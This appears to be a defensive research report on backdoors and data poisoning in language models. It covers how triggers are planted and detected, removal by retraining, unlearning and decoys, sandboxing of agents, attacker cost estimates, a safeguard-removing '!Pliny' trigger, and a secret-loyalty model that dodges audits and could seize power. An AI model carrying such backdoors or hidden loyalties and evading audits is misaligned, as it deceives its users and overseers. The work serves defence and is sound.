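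Ordinary text also makes the model harder to search. The backdoor in that experiment responded just as often to paths that had never appeared in the poison, so its trigger was a whole category of paths. A scanner that looks for one recurring string may find only scattered examples. Microsoft's scanner relies heavily on the model having memorised its poison, but Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorisation when they checked one of their own backdoors that responded to ordinary language.

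The planted behaviour can also look reasonable in context. A download command would be startling after a string of meaningless characters, but it looks normal when a user has asked for help setting up a machine.

One weakness of ordinary triggers is that similar text can also activate them. Hughes and colleagues trained a model to respond to various ways of naming Joe Biden, and it also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama up to 97% of the time. Testing across many subjects therefore has some chance of finding a trigger that has a meaning, but almost none of finding a random string.

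Other triggers have no phrase to search for. One of the backdoors in *ToxScreen* made a model speak negatively of a particular person whenever that person came up, so a tester would have to suspect that the person was a target. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which the trigger was spread over a whole conversation, or was the act of fine-tuning the model. A scan of the model as delivered could miss a fine-tuning trigger, because the customer activates the backdoor later by training the model.

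### Tracing a behaviour back to its source

After finding a trigger, a defender needs to find the documents that introduced it, so that the next model doesn't learn it too. A text search may be enough if the trigger is rare and the developer has kept the training data, but searching for an ordinary phrase will also return many harmless documents.

Text that leaks from a backdoored model can help defenders find the poisoned examples in its training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how similar in meaning 6,120 outputs from 12 backdoored models were to the data used to train them. The training examples that most often had a close match all contained the trigger. The dataset had about 2,600 examples, and matching outputs against billions of web pages would be a much larger job. Other methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a given output, but defenders can use them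 only after someone has seen the harmful output.

Finding one poisoned document doesn't always lead to the others. Poison Fountain generates new text for every request, so a search for copies would find nothing. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues instead used crawl records to trace one page in FineWeb to a site that traps crawlers in endless generated text. The page's address matched Common Crawl's record, and its capture time matched to the second. Developers who keep each document's address and capture time can remove everything from a suspect site in one step. If they discard this information during processing, they may have to judge each document by its content.

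### What a clean result means

A positive result can be strong evidence of a backdoor, because the defender can test a trigger that the scanner reconstructs. If the string reliably produces the same strange behaviour in the scanned model but not in comparable models, the scanned model probably has a backdoor.

How much a clean scan lowers the chance of a backdoor depends on which kinds the scanner can detect. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that a downloaded model has a backdoor, a figure invented for this example because nobody knows how common backdoors are. If every plausible backdoor were like the fixed-reply ones in Microsoft's tests, the scanner would miss 12% of them, and a clean result would lower the chance to about 0.12%. If only half were of that kind and the scanner missed all the others, a clean result would lower the chance only to 0.56%. The range of attacks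 a scanner covers can therefore matter more than its published hit rate.

A second scanner helps most if it works differently from the first. Microsoft's scanner does well with fixed strings that a model has memorised, while comparing activations does better with triggers that have a meaning. Multiplying the two miss rates gives the combined miss rate only if the methods miss backdoors independently of each other, which no study has established.

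A report that a data filter found no poison means little without a measurement of the filter's recall. The developer can measure recall with the same kind of harmless test documents that it uses to estimate p. The result applies only to poison that resembles those documents, and an attacker can write something different.

A clean scan is good evidence that an open model of up to about 14 billion parameters has no backdoor, introduced by fine-tuning, that gives a fixed reply to a memorised trigger. It is very weak evidence against a backdoor that came from web text, responds to ordinary language or makes an agent take a harmful action.

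## Removing a backdoor and limiting the harm it can do

Sometimes a defender knows that something is wrong because a scan has found a trigger or a supplier has admitted that a dataset was poisoned. More often, the defender has only a clean scan, which cannot rule out a backdoor. In either case, the defender can change the model by retraining, repairing or replacing it, or restrict what it can do.

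### Retraining and going back to a checkpoint

Retraining from scratch is the most thorough and most expensive way to repair a model. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model at $2.75 million, for about 56 days on 1,024 high-end chips. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports about €500,000 for another open model. Both figures cover only computing time, priced at $2 or €2 per chip-hour.

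Retraining also fails if too much poison stays in the data. In tests reported in *Potion* (2024), retraining from scratch without the poison the defender had found undid only 41% of the damage, because the examples the defender had missed put the trigger back. A method that repaired the existing model undid 94%. As with filters, success depends on how much poison remains. Finding 80% of 2,500 poisoned documents leaves 500, twice as many as the gibberish backdoor needed.

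Going back to an earlier checkpoint saves money only if the defender knows roughly when the model began reading poisoned data. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random, the first appears on average 1/251, or 0.4%, of the way through training, so a checkpoint from before it preserves almost no training. A riskier option is to go back to the 40% mark, when the model had read about 100 of them, since 100 were too few to plant that backdoor. But if the attacker placed 2,500, the model would have read 100 by the 4% mark. The defender must also clean the remaining data before continuing, because Souly and colleagues found that a long period of clean training did not make a checkpoint any harder to poison.

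Recovering from poisoned fine-tuning data is much cheaper, because the defender knows which checkpoint came before fine-tuning and can restart from it. Post-training took about 9 of Olmo 3's 56 days, including repeated runs to choose settings, which comes to roughly $440,000 at the same rate. Post-training the model in *EngGPT2* took 4,000 of 250,000 chip-hours, or about €8,000.

A defender can delete a suspicious adapter. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (Fu and Gao, 2026) notes that removing everything an adapter adds restores the base model exactly, so this also removes any backdoor trained into the adapter. It does not remove a backdoor in the base model itself.

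A customer who cannot retrain a model can switch to another one. The main work is testing the replacement and redoing any fine-tuning. Switching works best if the new model was trained on different data, since two models trained on the same poisoned collection may share a backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor when the trigger is known

Once the defender knows the trigger, repairing the model takes little computation. The simplest method is to train the model on text in which the trigger appears and nothing unusual follows. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) needed only 20 training steps, with the trigger in 1% of the samples.

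Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) remove backdoors by editing the model's weights, without any training, in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*. They compare the model's activations with and without the trigger, and treat the average difference as the backdoor's direction. They change the weights so that the model's layers can no longer produce activity in that direction. This direction overlaps with the ones involved in refusing harmful requests, so an edit that ignores the overlap makes the model more likely to comply with such requests. Their method therefore preserves four refusal directions. It left the lowest average attack success rate of the methods they compared, and the rate was 0% for backdoors that insert malicious code. The model's abilities and safety changed little.

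A backdoor can be easy to revive even if its success rate is zero after such an edit. Fu and Gao applied various published editing methods to small adapters, then trained the adapters on five poisoned examples. After one pass through those examples, the backdoor worked at least 92% of the time with nearly all the methods. A clean model needed two passes to learn it. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) describes a similar relapse in models that handle pictures and text, where backdoors removed by older methods returned after as few as 50 poisoned samples.

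The danger is narrower than these results suggest, because it arises only if the model is trained on more poisoned data. That could easily happen if a developer repairs a model and then fine-tunes it on new data from the same contaminated source. But even a clean model learned the backdoor after one more pass, so cleaning the data matters more than choosing the best editing method.

Repairs can also damage a model that never had a backdoor, which matters when the defender is acting only as a precaution. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) proposes measuring this damage by applying the same repair to a model that was never poisoned. In the paper's main test on image classifiers, seven of eight removal methods lowered the clean model's accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth ruined it. A developer with a trusted model of the same type can run this check before deciding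 whether a precautionary repair is worthwhile.

### Planting a decoy when the trigger is unknown

Ordinary clean training does not reliably remove an unknown backdoor, as the persistence experiments showed. Several teams have tried a less direct method, in which defenders plant a second backdoor, here called a decoy, with a trigger of their choosing. They then train the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that the unknown backdoor disappears as well.

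*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The hidden backdoors made the models answer harmful requests. The decoy had the same aim but a different trigger, and the researchers used 200 examples to plant it and 200 to remove it. Afterward, the hidden backdoors' success rates fell from 55–93% to 0–7%, measured on one reply to each of 99 requests. On the Llama model, fine-tuning on ordinary refusals left success rates of 24–88%. Another published method reduced one backdoor's success rate to 8% but also cut the model's helpfulness score from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10.

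Iwahana and colleagues assume the defender knows what the attacker wants the model to do. When the decoy was designed to trigger a different behavior from the hidden backdoor, the method did not reliably remove the hidden backdoor. The team suggests planting several decoys that trigger different behaviors, but this would take more computation and might harm the model.

Bouger and colleagues found a similar pattern with eight backdoors in each of several models. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French, but removing one that printed a fixed sentence left the French backdoor almost unchanged. The method also worked on two backdoors that Gaperon's developers had planted during pretraining. Removing either one removed the other. Training for the same number of steps on clean text without triggers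 removed no backdoors.

The backdoors that printed fixed sentences mostly survived when other kinds were removed. The agent backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted through web text may survive in the same way, because its payload was also a fixed string. All the triggers in the eight-backdoor experiment consisted of three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore strings of that form. A backdoor triggered by ordinary text might have been harder to remove.

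### Decoys in agents that use tools

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test on agents. The test used Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, in a simulation of office work, banking and everyday tasks. The triggers were the user's location, the user's network address, the language of the request, or a very formal style. The planted actions included deleting files, sending a file to an outsider, changing a password and transferring money. Before any defence was applied, the model took the planted action in nearly every test with the trigger and almost never without it.

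The team then tested the case where the defender knows neither the backdoor's trigger nor its action, by planting a decoy that differed from the original in both. The paper describes the decoy's action as benign, but the actions it tested came from the same list of harmful actions used for the original backdoors. A real defender should choose a harmless action.

In 15 of the 115 experiments, the decoy failed to install. In the other 100, planting it had these effects on the original backdoor:

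| Outcome | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Rerouted | 19 |
| Partly survived | 10 |
| Persisted | 15 |

Rerouting happens because the model learns to recognise a trigger and to carry out an action as partly separate skills. Suppose the original backdoor deletes files when a request is in French, and the decoy transfers money when a request is in Arabic. After training on the decoy, the model can still recognise French as a trigger but respond by transferring money instead of deleting files. The team could measure the two skills separately because it had trained the agents to announce each trigger with a set phrase before acting.

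They counted a backdoor as rerouted if the agent still recognised the old trigger but had stopped taking the old action. In 8 of the 19 cases, the old trigger set off the decoy's action at least half the time. This was more common when both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages (6 of 10 cases), than when the types differed (2 of 9). When the types matched, the original action never fully persisted. The team also found some rerouting among the backdoors it had counted as erased.

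The second step, training the agent to ignore the decoy's trigger, removed almost all the surviving backdoors. In 22 detailed runs, the agent learned to carry on with the user's task. The original backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of them, and performance on normal tasks dropped by about 4 percentage points. In 18 other runs, the agent learned to acknowledge the decoy's trigger and decline the harmful action, and the original backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 14. Carrying on with the task looks like the better choice, though the difference could be due to chance. Relatively few of these runs began with an original backdoor that had fully persisted, so the results are weaker evidence about the most persistent backdoors.

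An attacker can make the first step, planting a decoy, less effective by planting several backdoors together. With two to four backdoors in one model, the decoy erased only 28 of 78 (36%). Most of the additional survivors were rerouted or weakened. Removing the decoy then brought 19 of 21 backdoors below 5%. In a separate test, the team assumed the defender had discovered one of the original triggers. Training the agent to ignore that trigger also suppressed 52 of the 60 other backdoors (87%). Removing the network-address backdoor had the least effect on the others.

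An agent can behave normally again and still retain traces of the trigger. Huang and colleagues used a technique that estimates which words a model's internal activity favours at each layer. In their published example, an agent that had once transferred money now answered normally, but words linked to the old trigger were still among the ten strongest candidates at some layers.

All of these results come from one 8-billion-parameter model and one simulated environment. The team planted every backdoor by fine-tuning on a half-poisoned dataset and designed none of them to survive later training, but some lasted longer than others. The researchers then retrained five of the most persistent backdoors using recordings from a different teacher model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but the next round of fine-tuning erased four of the five.

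The set phrases are another reason for caution. Every backdoor made the agent announce a trigger before acting, so the decoy and the original shared a format, and that may be why removing one disrupted the other. This could also explain why decoys with different actions worked here but were unreliable in chat models. A real attacker would have no reason to include an announcement.

Each training run needed only one high-end chip, so anyone who has the weights can plant and remove a decoy as a precaution without much compute. This precaution does not justify giving an agent access to anything the defender would otherwise protect.

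### Limiting what an agent can do

Hu and colleagues argue that monitoring actions is more practical than guaranteeing clean data. Whatever the trigger is, the agent must eventually run a command or call a tool, and software outside the model can block that action. A team can do this while still investigating, even without access to the weights.

Isolation means running the agent in a sandbox, a separate environment with limited access to the rest of the machine and the internet. In a sandbox that connects only to approved addresses, the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted could not download its script, even when the trigger appeared. The restriction would also prevent the agent from browsing freely or installing software from new sources. The sandbox should include the editor and project files, because the Miasma worm started through configuration files without any action by the model.

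Least privilege means giving an agent only the tools and credentials that its job requires. The agents that Boisvert and colleagues poisoned could leak customer details because they had a tool that sent data to any address. If an agent never needs such a tool, removing it doesn't affect the agent's work. But each permission removed from a general assistant prevents it from doing a task it could do before.

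Approved-action lists go further and block every action not on the list. They suit an agent with a narrow job, such as one that looks up orders and issues small refunds. A coding agent needs too many commands for a short list, and a long list will contain commands an attacker can use. The list should also restrict details such as the recipient of a payment, because a permitted tool can still do harm.

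Human confirmation is best kept for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and sending data outside the organisation. If an agent asks for confirmation too often, people start approving without reading. They may also approve a harmful command that fits the task they gave the agent, such as a download during software setup.

Screening uses a program or a second model to check each action before it runs. Results so far are uneven. In customer service, the reviewing models that Boisvert and colleagues tried either missed the malicious actions or flagged many legitimate ones. Fu and Gao report that a filter analysing the structure of commands stopped every attack in tests covering six kinds of disguise. That kind of filter suits commands with a recognisable harmful form, but it would have little to detect when an agent sends an ordinary email to the wrong person.

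Even a low rate of false alarms can make an agent tiresome to use. If a screener wrongly stops 1% of harmless actions and a task takes 50 actions, it will interrupt about two tasks in five (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39). A team can reduce these interruptions by screening only actions that could do serious damage and relying on the sandbox to limit harm from the rest.

Containment can also help the team remove a backdoor. When the system blocks a suspicious action, the team should keep everything the agent had read, because the trigger is probably in it. The team may be able to identify the trigger by testing parts of that text, and then use the methods for known backdoors, which take less work.

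### Biased advice and subtly flawed code

Containment works on actions because a defender can say in advance which ones are forbidden. A sandbox would let biased advice through because it breaks no such rule. The user asked for a recommendation, and a recommendation for one company's printer looks the same whether the model reached it fairly or learned it from planted text.

Repairing the model is more promising here, at least for a developer that has the training data. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) studied models that had learned to distort the documents they summarised. Its method looks for the training examples that most influenced the bad behaviour, then trains the model away from them. It restored normal behaviour in 85% to 87% of cases. But poison made up 5% to 20% of the training data, and it would be much harder to find at the 0.1% or less that shifted opinions in pretraining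 experiments. Customers can compare a model's advice with advice from other developers' models, especially on subjects where someone would profit from a bias, though this will miss a bias that all the models learned from the same web pages.

Subtly flawed code is dangerous because it leaves the sandbox. An agent can write a weakness into a program without taking any forbidden action. The harm comes later, when the program runs with its own permissions. Hu and colleagues are particularly concerned about a backdoor that adds different flaws to each project, but nobody has shown that web poisoning can plant one that lasts. The Sleeper Agents models did write insecure code when triggered, but only after deliberate fine-tuning. A team should therefore treat an agent's code like a contribution from a stranger, with security checks, tests and human review of the parts that handle passwords, payments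 or personal data. These checks also catch some accidental mistakes, so they are worth having even if there is no backdoor.

### Choosing a response

The right response to a suspected backdoor depends on what it does and how much of the training the defender controls. If the backdoor triggers harmful actions, containment always comes first because it takes effect immediately.

| Suspected behaviour | Developer controls the training data | Customer has the weights but not the original data | Customer uses a hosted model |
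|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful action by an agent | Contain the agent. Go back to the checkpoint before the suspect dataset and redo post-training. If the poison came from pretraining, clean the data before the next full run. | Contain the agent. Delete any suspect adapter. Unlearn a known trigger, or try decoys if it is unknown. Replace the model if the supplier is in doubt. | Contain the agent, keep records of blocked actions and report them to the supplier. Switch models if the supplier cannot explain them. |
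| Gibberish or forbidden answers after a trigger | Unlearn the trigger, remove its source and test again after further training. | Unlearn a known trigger, or use a decoy with the same aim. Check that the model still refuses harmful requests. | Filter inputs that contain a known trigger, screen the replies and report the problem. |
| Biased advice without a trigger | Find and remove the influential examples, then retrain the affected stage. | Fine-tune on balanced examples and compare the results with other models. | Compare with other models and keep the model away from decisions where the bias matters. |
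| Subtly flawed code | Remove the suspect data, retrain the affected stage and review code the model has already written. | Review and test all code. Replace the model if flaws keep following the same pattern. | Review and test all code, and switch models if the pattern continues. |

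## Comparing the attacker's costs with the defender's

Planting poison in comments on other people's websites costs about c × n / p, where c is the price per attempt, n is the number of poisoned documents needed, and p is the probability that a planted comment is included in the training data. Experiments have measured n for several behaviours, and Graf and colleagues estimate p at 0.13%. Nobody has published a figure for c, so any value for it is an assumption.

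### What a comment campaign would cost

Suppose the attacker spends 1 cent on each page they try, within a range of 0.1 to 10 cents. This covers finding the page, checking whether it accepts comments and posting one if it does. Only about one page in 30 has a comment section, so each posted comment costs about 30 cents, within a range of 3 cents to $3. The low figure might cover automated software, and the high one might pay a person to write and post each comment.

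| Documents needed | Pages tried | Cost at 0.1, 1 and 10 cents per page | What the attacker gets | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 190,000 | $190; $1,900; $19,000 | Gibberish after a rare trigger | Strong for pretrained models of up to 13 billion parameters. Survival through post-training is known only from about 600 documents. |
| 2,500 | 1.9 million | $1,900; $19,000; $190,000 | A harmful command from an agent on 1.4% of triggered prompts, with 32 tries each | Weak: a single training run |
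| 500,000 | 385 million | $385,000; $3.85 million; $38.5 million | The same command on 10.5% or 92.7% of prompts, depending on the trigger, with 32 tries each | Fairly strong at 4 billion parameters, with three runs per trigger. Nobody has tested larger models. |

The true costs are probably higher, because the 0.13% figure doesn't account for moderators deleting comments or crawlers never returning. If only one comment in ten were still there when a crawler came back, every cost would be ten times higher.

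A tenfold change in any input changes the cost tenfold, so the inputs that can vary most matter most. The attacker's choice of behaviour can change n by a factor of 2,000. The choice of route can change p by a factor of up to 770, from 0.13% for a comment to nearly 100% for a dataset the developer has already decided to use. The assumed price varies only a hundredfold. An assessor should therefore decide which behaviours would do real damage before refining the assumed price of a comment.

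The main limit on the largest attack may be the risk of detection rather than money, because someone would very likely notice the number of comments it would require. An average Common Crawl snapshot in Olmo 3's data held about 2.4 billion documents, and roughly 83 million of them would have had comment sections. Getting 500,000 poisoned documents into training would take about 12.6 million comments, or one on every seventh such page. If the attacker used only pages that accept comments without an account, they would need about two-thirds of those pages.

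The defender's costs depend on whether they act before or after training. Olmo 3 cost about $2.75 million to train, so a filter that added 1% would cost $27,500. If it stopped nine in ten poisoned documents, it would raise the cost of the gibberish attack from $1,900 to $19,000, an increase smaller than the cost of the filter. The same filter would add almost $35 million to the cost of the strong agent backdoor. Without a filter, a $1,900 attack could in the worst case force a $2.75 million retraining, though unlearning a known trigger would be far cheaper.

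### One compromised supplier

An attacker gets much more from each document by corrupting a fine-tuning dataset than by poisoning web documents. In tests by Boisvert and colleagues, 100 poisoned examples made an agent leak customer data in 97.1% of single tries. The 2,500 web documents in the table produced a harmful command in 0.07% of single tries.

The cost of compromising a supplier is unknown, but we can calculate when it would be cheaper than the $3.85 million comment campaign. If each attempt costs C and has a probability q of getting the poisoned version adopted before anyone notices, the expected cost of a success is C / q. At q = 10%, compromising a supplier would be cheaper if each attempt cost less than $385,000. The attackers behind the Miasma worm repeatedly took over accounts of well-known publishers, which suggests that the real cost per attempt is often much lower.

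The comment campaign could make up some of the difference by poisoning more than one model, because several developers may crawl the same pages. If ten developers trained on the poisoned comments and the backdoor survived in every model, the cost per model would fall to $385,000.

Large developers make or commission much of their post-training data, so an outsider has fewer chances to corrupt it. *AI Integrity*, a policy report by Banerjee and Aarne (2026), suggests that an attacker would usually need an insider. Banerjee and Aarne also suspect that companies vet this data less strictly than web data, because they expect attacks from the public and underestimate the risk from their own staff. Zhang, Rando and colleagues reported earlier that developers often check post-training data by hand. Vetting may differ between companies, and a developer can easily find out how strict its own is.

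### Why growth might favour the attacker

If a developer trains on ten times as many web pages, a comment on a random page is up to ten times as likely to reach the training data. If the attack needs a fixed share of that data, the number of poisoned documents required also rises tenfold, so the attacker needs to post at least as many comments as before. If it needs a fixed number of documents, the attacker may need only a tenth as many comments.

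The defender's costs rise at the same time, because a filter has to process the whole corpus. The model also becomes a more valuable target as more people rely on it. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. They also describe a scenario in which a few coding agents write most new software, so an attacker who corrupts one can weaken programs throughout the economy.

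They add that an attacker could still get past a filter with 99.9% recall. Getting enough poison through for a simple backdoor would take about 287 million poisoned tokens, which is only 0.00029% of a corpus of 100 trillion. But the attacker pays for each document, so at 1 cent per page, the filter would raise the cost from $1,900 to $1.9 million.

Some evidence from real models suggests that one person's text can have a large effect. A researcher known as Pliny the Liberator publishes prompts that defeat models' safeguards. According to an earlier post by Banerjee, xAI trained Grok 4 on X posts that were full of these prompts, and typing "!Pliny" was then enough to remove the model's safeguards. Banerjee considers this an accident. Banerjee and Aarne also describe a deliberate case, in which Pliny planted a backdoor in the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by placing text in public code repositories.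 But Banerjee's earlier post said he knew of no evidence that Pliny had secretly poisoned repositories. Neither account compares the model with one trained without Pliny's text, so both are weaker evidence than the experiments.

The Pravda network, a group of about 150 Russian websites, has published millions of articles apparently written for AI crawlers, but Banerjee found no good evidence that they had changed a model through training. This fits the finding that shifting a model's opinions requires a share of its training data, whereas a simple backdoor requires only a fixed number of documents. Chatbots do sometimes cite the sites, but mostly through live search and on subjects where reliable sources are scarce.

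The case for growing leverage is strong for simple backdoors and uncertain for dangerous ones. A larger corpus helps the attacker only if the extra text comes from pages that strangers can edit, but developers also add licensed, private and synthetic text. For the agent backdoor, nobody knows whether success depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the corpus. If the number matters, an attacker could plant the backdoor in a ten-trillion-token corpus for the same $3.85 million. If the share matters, they would need 50 million documents and have to try about 38 billion pages, roughly 16 times as many as an average Common Crawl snapshot contains. An experiment that settled this would change the assessment more than refining p or c any further.

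Hu and colleagues think the most important question their work leaves open is whether backdoors become predictably more persistent as models get larger. The success rates they measured showed no sign of levelling off by 4 billion parameters.

### Why moving second might favour the defender

Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because attackers must choose their poisoned documents before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. Once a developer has stored the text, attackers can't revise it, and the developer can search it years later with methods that didn't exist when the attackers wrote it.

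An ordinary backdoor's trigger has to appear somewhere in the training text, so Banerjee suggests running the whole stored dataset through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour, which could reveal both the backdoor and its trigger. He notes that this would be expensive, and that the developer would need a copy of the data that nobody had tampered with and might need to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

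By a rough calculation, one pass over all the pretraining data would take about a third as much computation as pretraining, because processing a token takes about a third of the computation of training on it. It would take more if the model also had to write replies. Checking only the 0.8% of pages that accept comments without an account would take about 0.3% of the computation of pretraining, but it would miss poison on websites the attacker owns. Banerjee proposes the idea but reports no test of it.

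Defenders benefit from moving second only if they check for tampering. Anthropic cited this advantage to explain why it published the 250-document result, which it hoped would motivate defenders to act, so it was describing what defenders could do rather than what they already do. Banerjee would not be surprised if developers in a hurry skipped even simple checks. He and Aarne doubt that market incentives alone will fund the research and engineering needed.

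If filters are public, attackers can study them beforehand and write poison to get past them, so Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping filters secret. However, feedback from Olmo's public filters gave Graf and colleagues' planted comments no significant advantage, which suggests that secrecy helps little when a filter scores the whole page. It may help more when a filter is designed to recognise poison. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from measuring how well a filter works.

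Inspecting training data may not be enough if the poisoned examples seem harmless. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, whose poisoned examples a language model failed to pick out even when told exactly how the attack worked. They also describe "inductive backdoors", where the model learns both a trigger and a harmful behaviour by generalising from training data that contains neither. Both attacks used fine-tuning data, so they are more worrying for someone who buys a dataset than for someone who crawls the web.

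After a model is released, the attacker can also test whether the backdoor worked and decide when to use it. If it failed, they can change the text before data is collected for the next model. The defender's advantage is therefore greatest between data collection and release, and only a developer that holds both the data and the weights has it. A company that uses a hosted model has neither, so the advantage Anthropic describes doesn't directly protect it.

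### What makes web poisoning unattractive

An attacker who posts a poisoned comment must wait for a crawler to collect it, a developer to train on it and the finished model to reach users. Banerjee and Aarne call this method "spray and pray". The attacker can't speed up the process or test the result along the way.

Delay is a particular problem for an attacker using the agent backdoor that Hu and colleagues tested. Its payload relies on one fixed web address, so the attacker has to keep control of that address from the first comment until the last use. A defender who discovers the address can block it and disable the whole campaign. An attacker could use several addresses, but would have less poisoned data for each one.

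The attacker also doesn't know what later training will do. Hu and colleagues point out, for example, that nobody knows how midtraining would affect their backdoor.

Prompt injection, or placing hostile instructions where an agent will read them, is often a cheaper way to get the same result. It needs no poisoned training data and works immediately. In the study by Boisvert and colleagues, unpoisoned agents obeyed such instructions 17% of the time in one test and 41% in another. Hu and colleagues' rare-string backdoor worked in only 1.8% of single tries, and the attacker still had to place the string where the agent would read it. These figures come from different models and tasks, and newer agents may resist injection better. Still, an attacker who can already put text in front of an agent has little reason to spend millions on a rare trigger.

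Web poisoning makes more sense for an attacker when the trigger occurs naturally on the victim's machine, as a company's file paths do, or when the aim is to influence opinions. Defenders should worry more about these cases than about the strange strings that most experiments have used as triggers.

These handicaps also affect who is likely to try. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, because they have patience, money and strategic aims. They think ordinary criminals have little reason to try, because ransomware pays better. That seems right for attacks that make a model produce gibberish or biased answers, but less so for a backdoor that runs code on a victim's computer, since criminals already profit from that kind of access.

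### Who pays for protection and who benefits

An attacker with several routes will choose the cheapest. Suppose a comment campaign costs $3.85 million and corrupting a supplier costs $50,000 (a figure invented for this example). A better web filter doesn't help against this attacker, because corrupting the supplier still costs $50,000. To raise the attacker's cost, the defender has to make the supplier route more expensive.

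Economists call this a weakest-link problem. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* compares it with total-effort problems, where protection depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, and best-shot problems, where it depends only on the largest single effort. In all three cases protection is a public good. People benefit from it whether or not they contribute, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. In Varian's model, the party with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level of protection in the weakest-link case, while the party with the most to gain relative to its costs sets it in the other two.

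Some defences against poisoning depend on everyone's total effort, some on the weakest link, and some on the best single effort. Moderation across millions of websites is close to total effort, since each site that removes spam slightly lowers the attacker's chances. The weakest link in a chain of software suppliers is its least careful member, who determines how safe the whole chain is. Finding poison in a public dataset depends on the best single effort, because one competent team can publish the bad addresses and everyone else can delete them.

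| Who pays | For what | Who else benefits | Likely level of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website owners | Moderation, accounts and limits on posting | Every developer that crawls the site | Enough to keep readers from complaining |
| Dataset maintainers | Fingerprints, delayed copies and records of origin | Every developer that uses the data | Too low unless large users help to pay |
| Model hubs | Scanning uploads and protecting accounts | Everyone who downloads a model | Better for malware than for backdoors in weights, which are harder to find |
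| Developers | Screening data and testing whether backdoors survive | Customers and the people they serve | Depends on how much of the harm the developer would bear |
| Users | Sandboxes and limited permissions | Few others | Highest, because the user gets most of the benefit |

People may not use a defence even after it has been paid for. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* observes that most people leave their systems unprotected even though security tools are readily available, and it analyses the problem with the same three cases. The fingerprints for image datasets could go unused in this way, because a developer who checks them loses some harmless pictures and bears that loss alone.

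Suppliers of widely used software can avoid some of these problems. Most pages with comments use WordPress, so Graf and colleagues suggest that safeguards built into such platforms could protect a large part of the web at once. A platform's developers could therefore do more than thousands of site owners acting separately.

Governments can also pay for best-shot work. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the US government organise exercises in which security companies try to poison frontier models, set up a centre where developers and security agencies share information about threats, and fund research on detection. A large developer could pay for much of this too, but its competitors would benefit without paying.

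### How much protection is worth buying

In 2002, the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a model of how much a company should spend on security. If the company spends z, the chance of a damaging attack is S(z), and the attack would cause a loss of L. The company chooses z to minimise z + S(z) × L, the sum of its spending and its remaining expected loss.

Suppose a company that buys AI models faces a 1% chance (v) of losing $10 million (L), an expected loss of $100,000. In one simple version of the model, spending z on a defence reduces the chance of loss to S(z) = v / (1 + αz), where 1/α is the amount that halves the risk. The best spending is then (√(αvL) − 1) / α. If $20,000 halves the risk, the company should spend about $24,700. If halving it takes $200,000, the formula gives a negative number, so the company should spend nothing on that defence.

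For two broad families of S, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. In this example, the limit is $37,000. Later researchers found other functions for which the limit fails, so it is a rule of thumb. It is still a useful check on a proposal to spend $200,000 a year on scanning models.

The model has two weaknesses here. Nobody knows v for poisoning, and it changes when attackers switch targets because one has become harder to attack. The model also counts only the company's own loss. If a backdoor in a popular model had a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, the 37% limit would allow spending of up to $3.7 million. A developer that expected to bear only a tenth of the harm would spend at most $370,000. Liability and regulation can narrow that gap by making the developer bear more of the harm.

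### A model with a concealed loyalty

The potential harm is greatest if the planted behaviour is a secret loyalty, meaning that the model covertly advances the interests of one person, company or state. This behaviour can vary with the situation, unlike a fixed payload, so the model might give slanted advice to one official and write weak code for another. Banerjee argues that such a model could also pass its loyalty to later models it helps to train, and that a very capable one could seize power for whoever it serves.

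This threat depends on the assumptions that training can reliably give a model a chosen disposition and that other people can't easily prove the disposition is there. Banerjee finds both assumptions plausible but uncertain. Banerjee and Aarne wrote in June 2026 that models still lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for an attacker, but might soon acquire them.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built the first test models with a narrow secret loyalty by fine-tuning open models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favour one politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would help the politician, the model encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise, it was meant to behave like a normal assistant.

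All three models showed the loyalty in about 70% of test conversations that met the condition. They showed it in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that didn't, and in at most 1% when the user's views would have helped a different politician. Auditors who could only talk to the models tried five methods, including asking direct questions and writing the start of the model's answer. None revealed the loyalty unless the auditor knew which politician to ask about, and even then the highest success rate on any model was 17%.

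The loyalty was much harder to plant than a simple backdoor. The team used about 60,000 training conversations, including examples of when not to act, while a backdoor in which a fixed phrase set off a fixed reply needed fewer than 900 examples on the same 7-billion-parameter model. The loyalty also survived when the team mixed the poison into up to 32 times as much data in total, while keeping the number of times the model saw poison at about 48,000. This is another hint that the number of times a model sees poison matters more than the poison's share of the data, though the team didn't look for the smallest number that would work.

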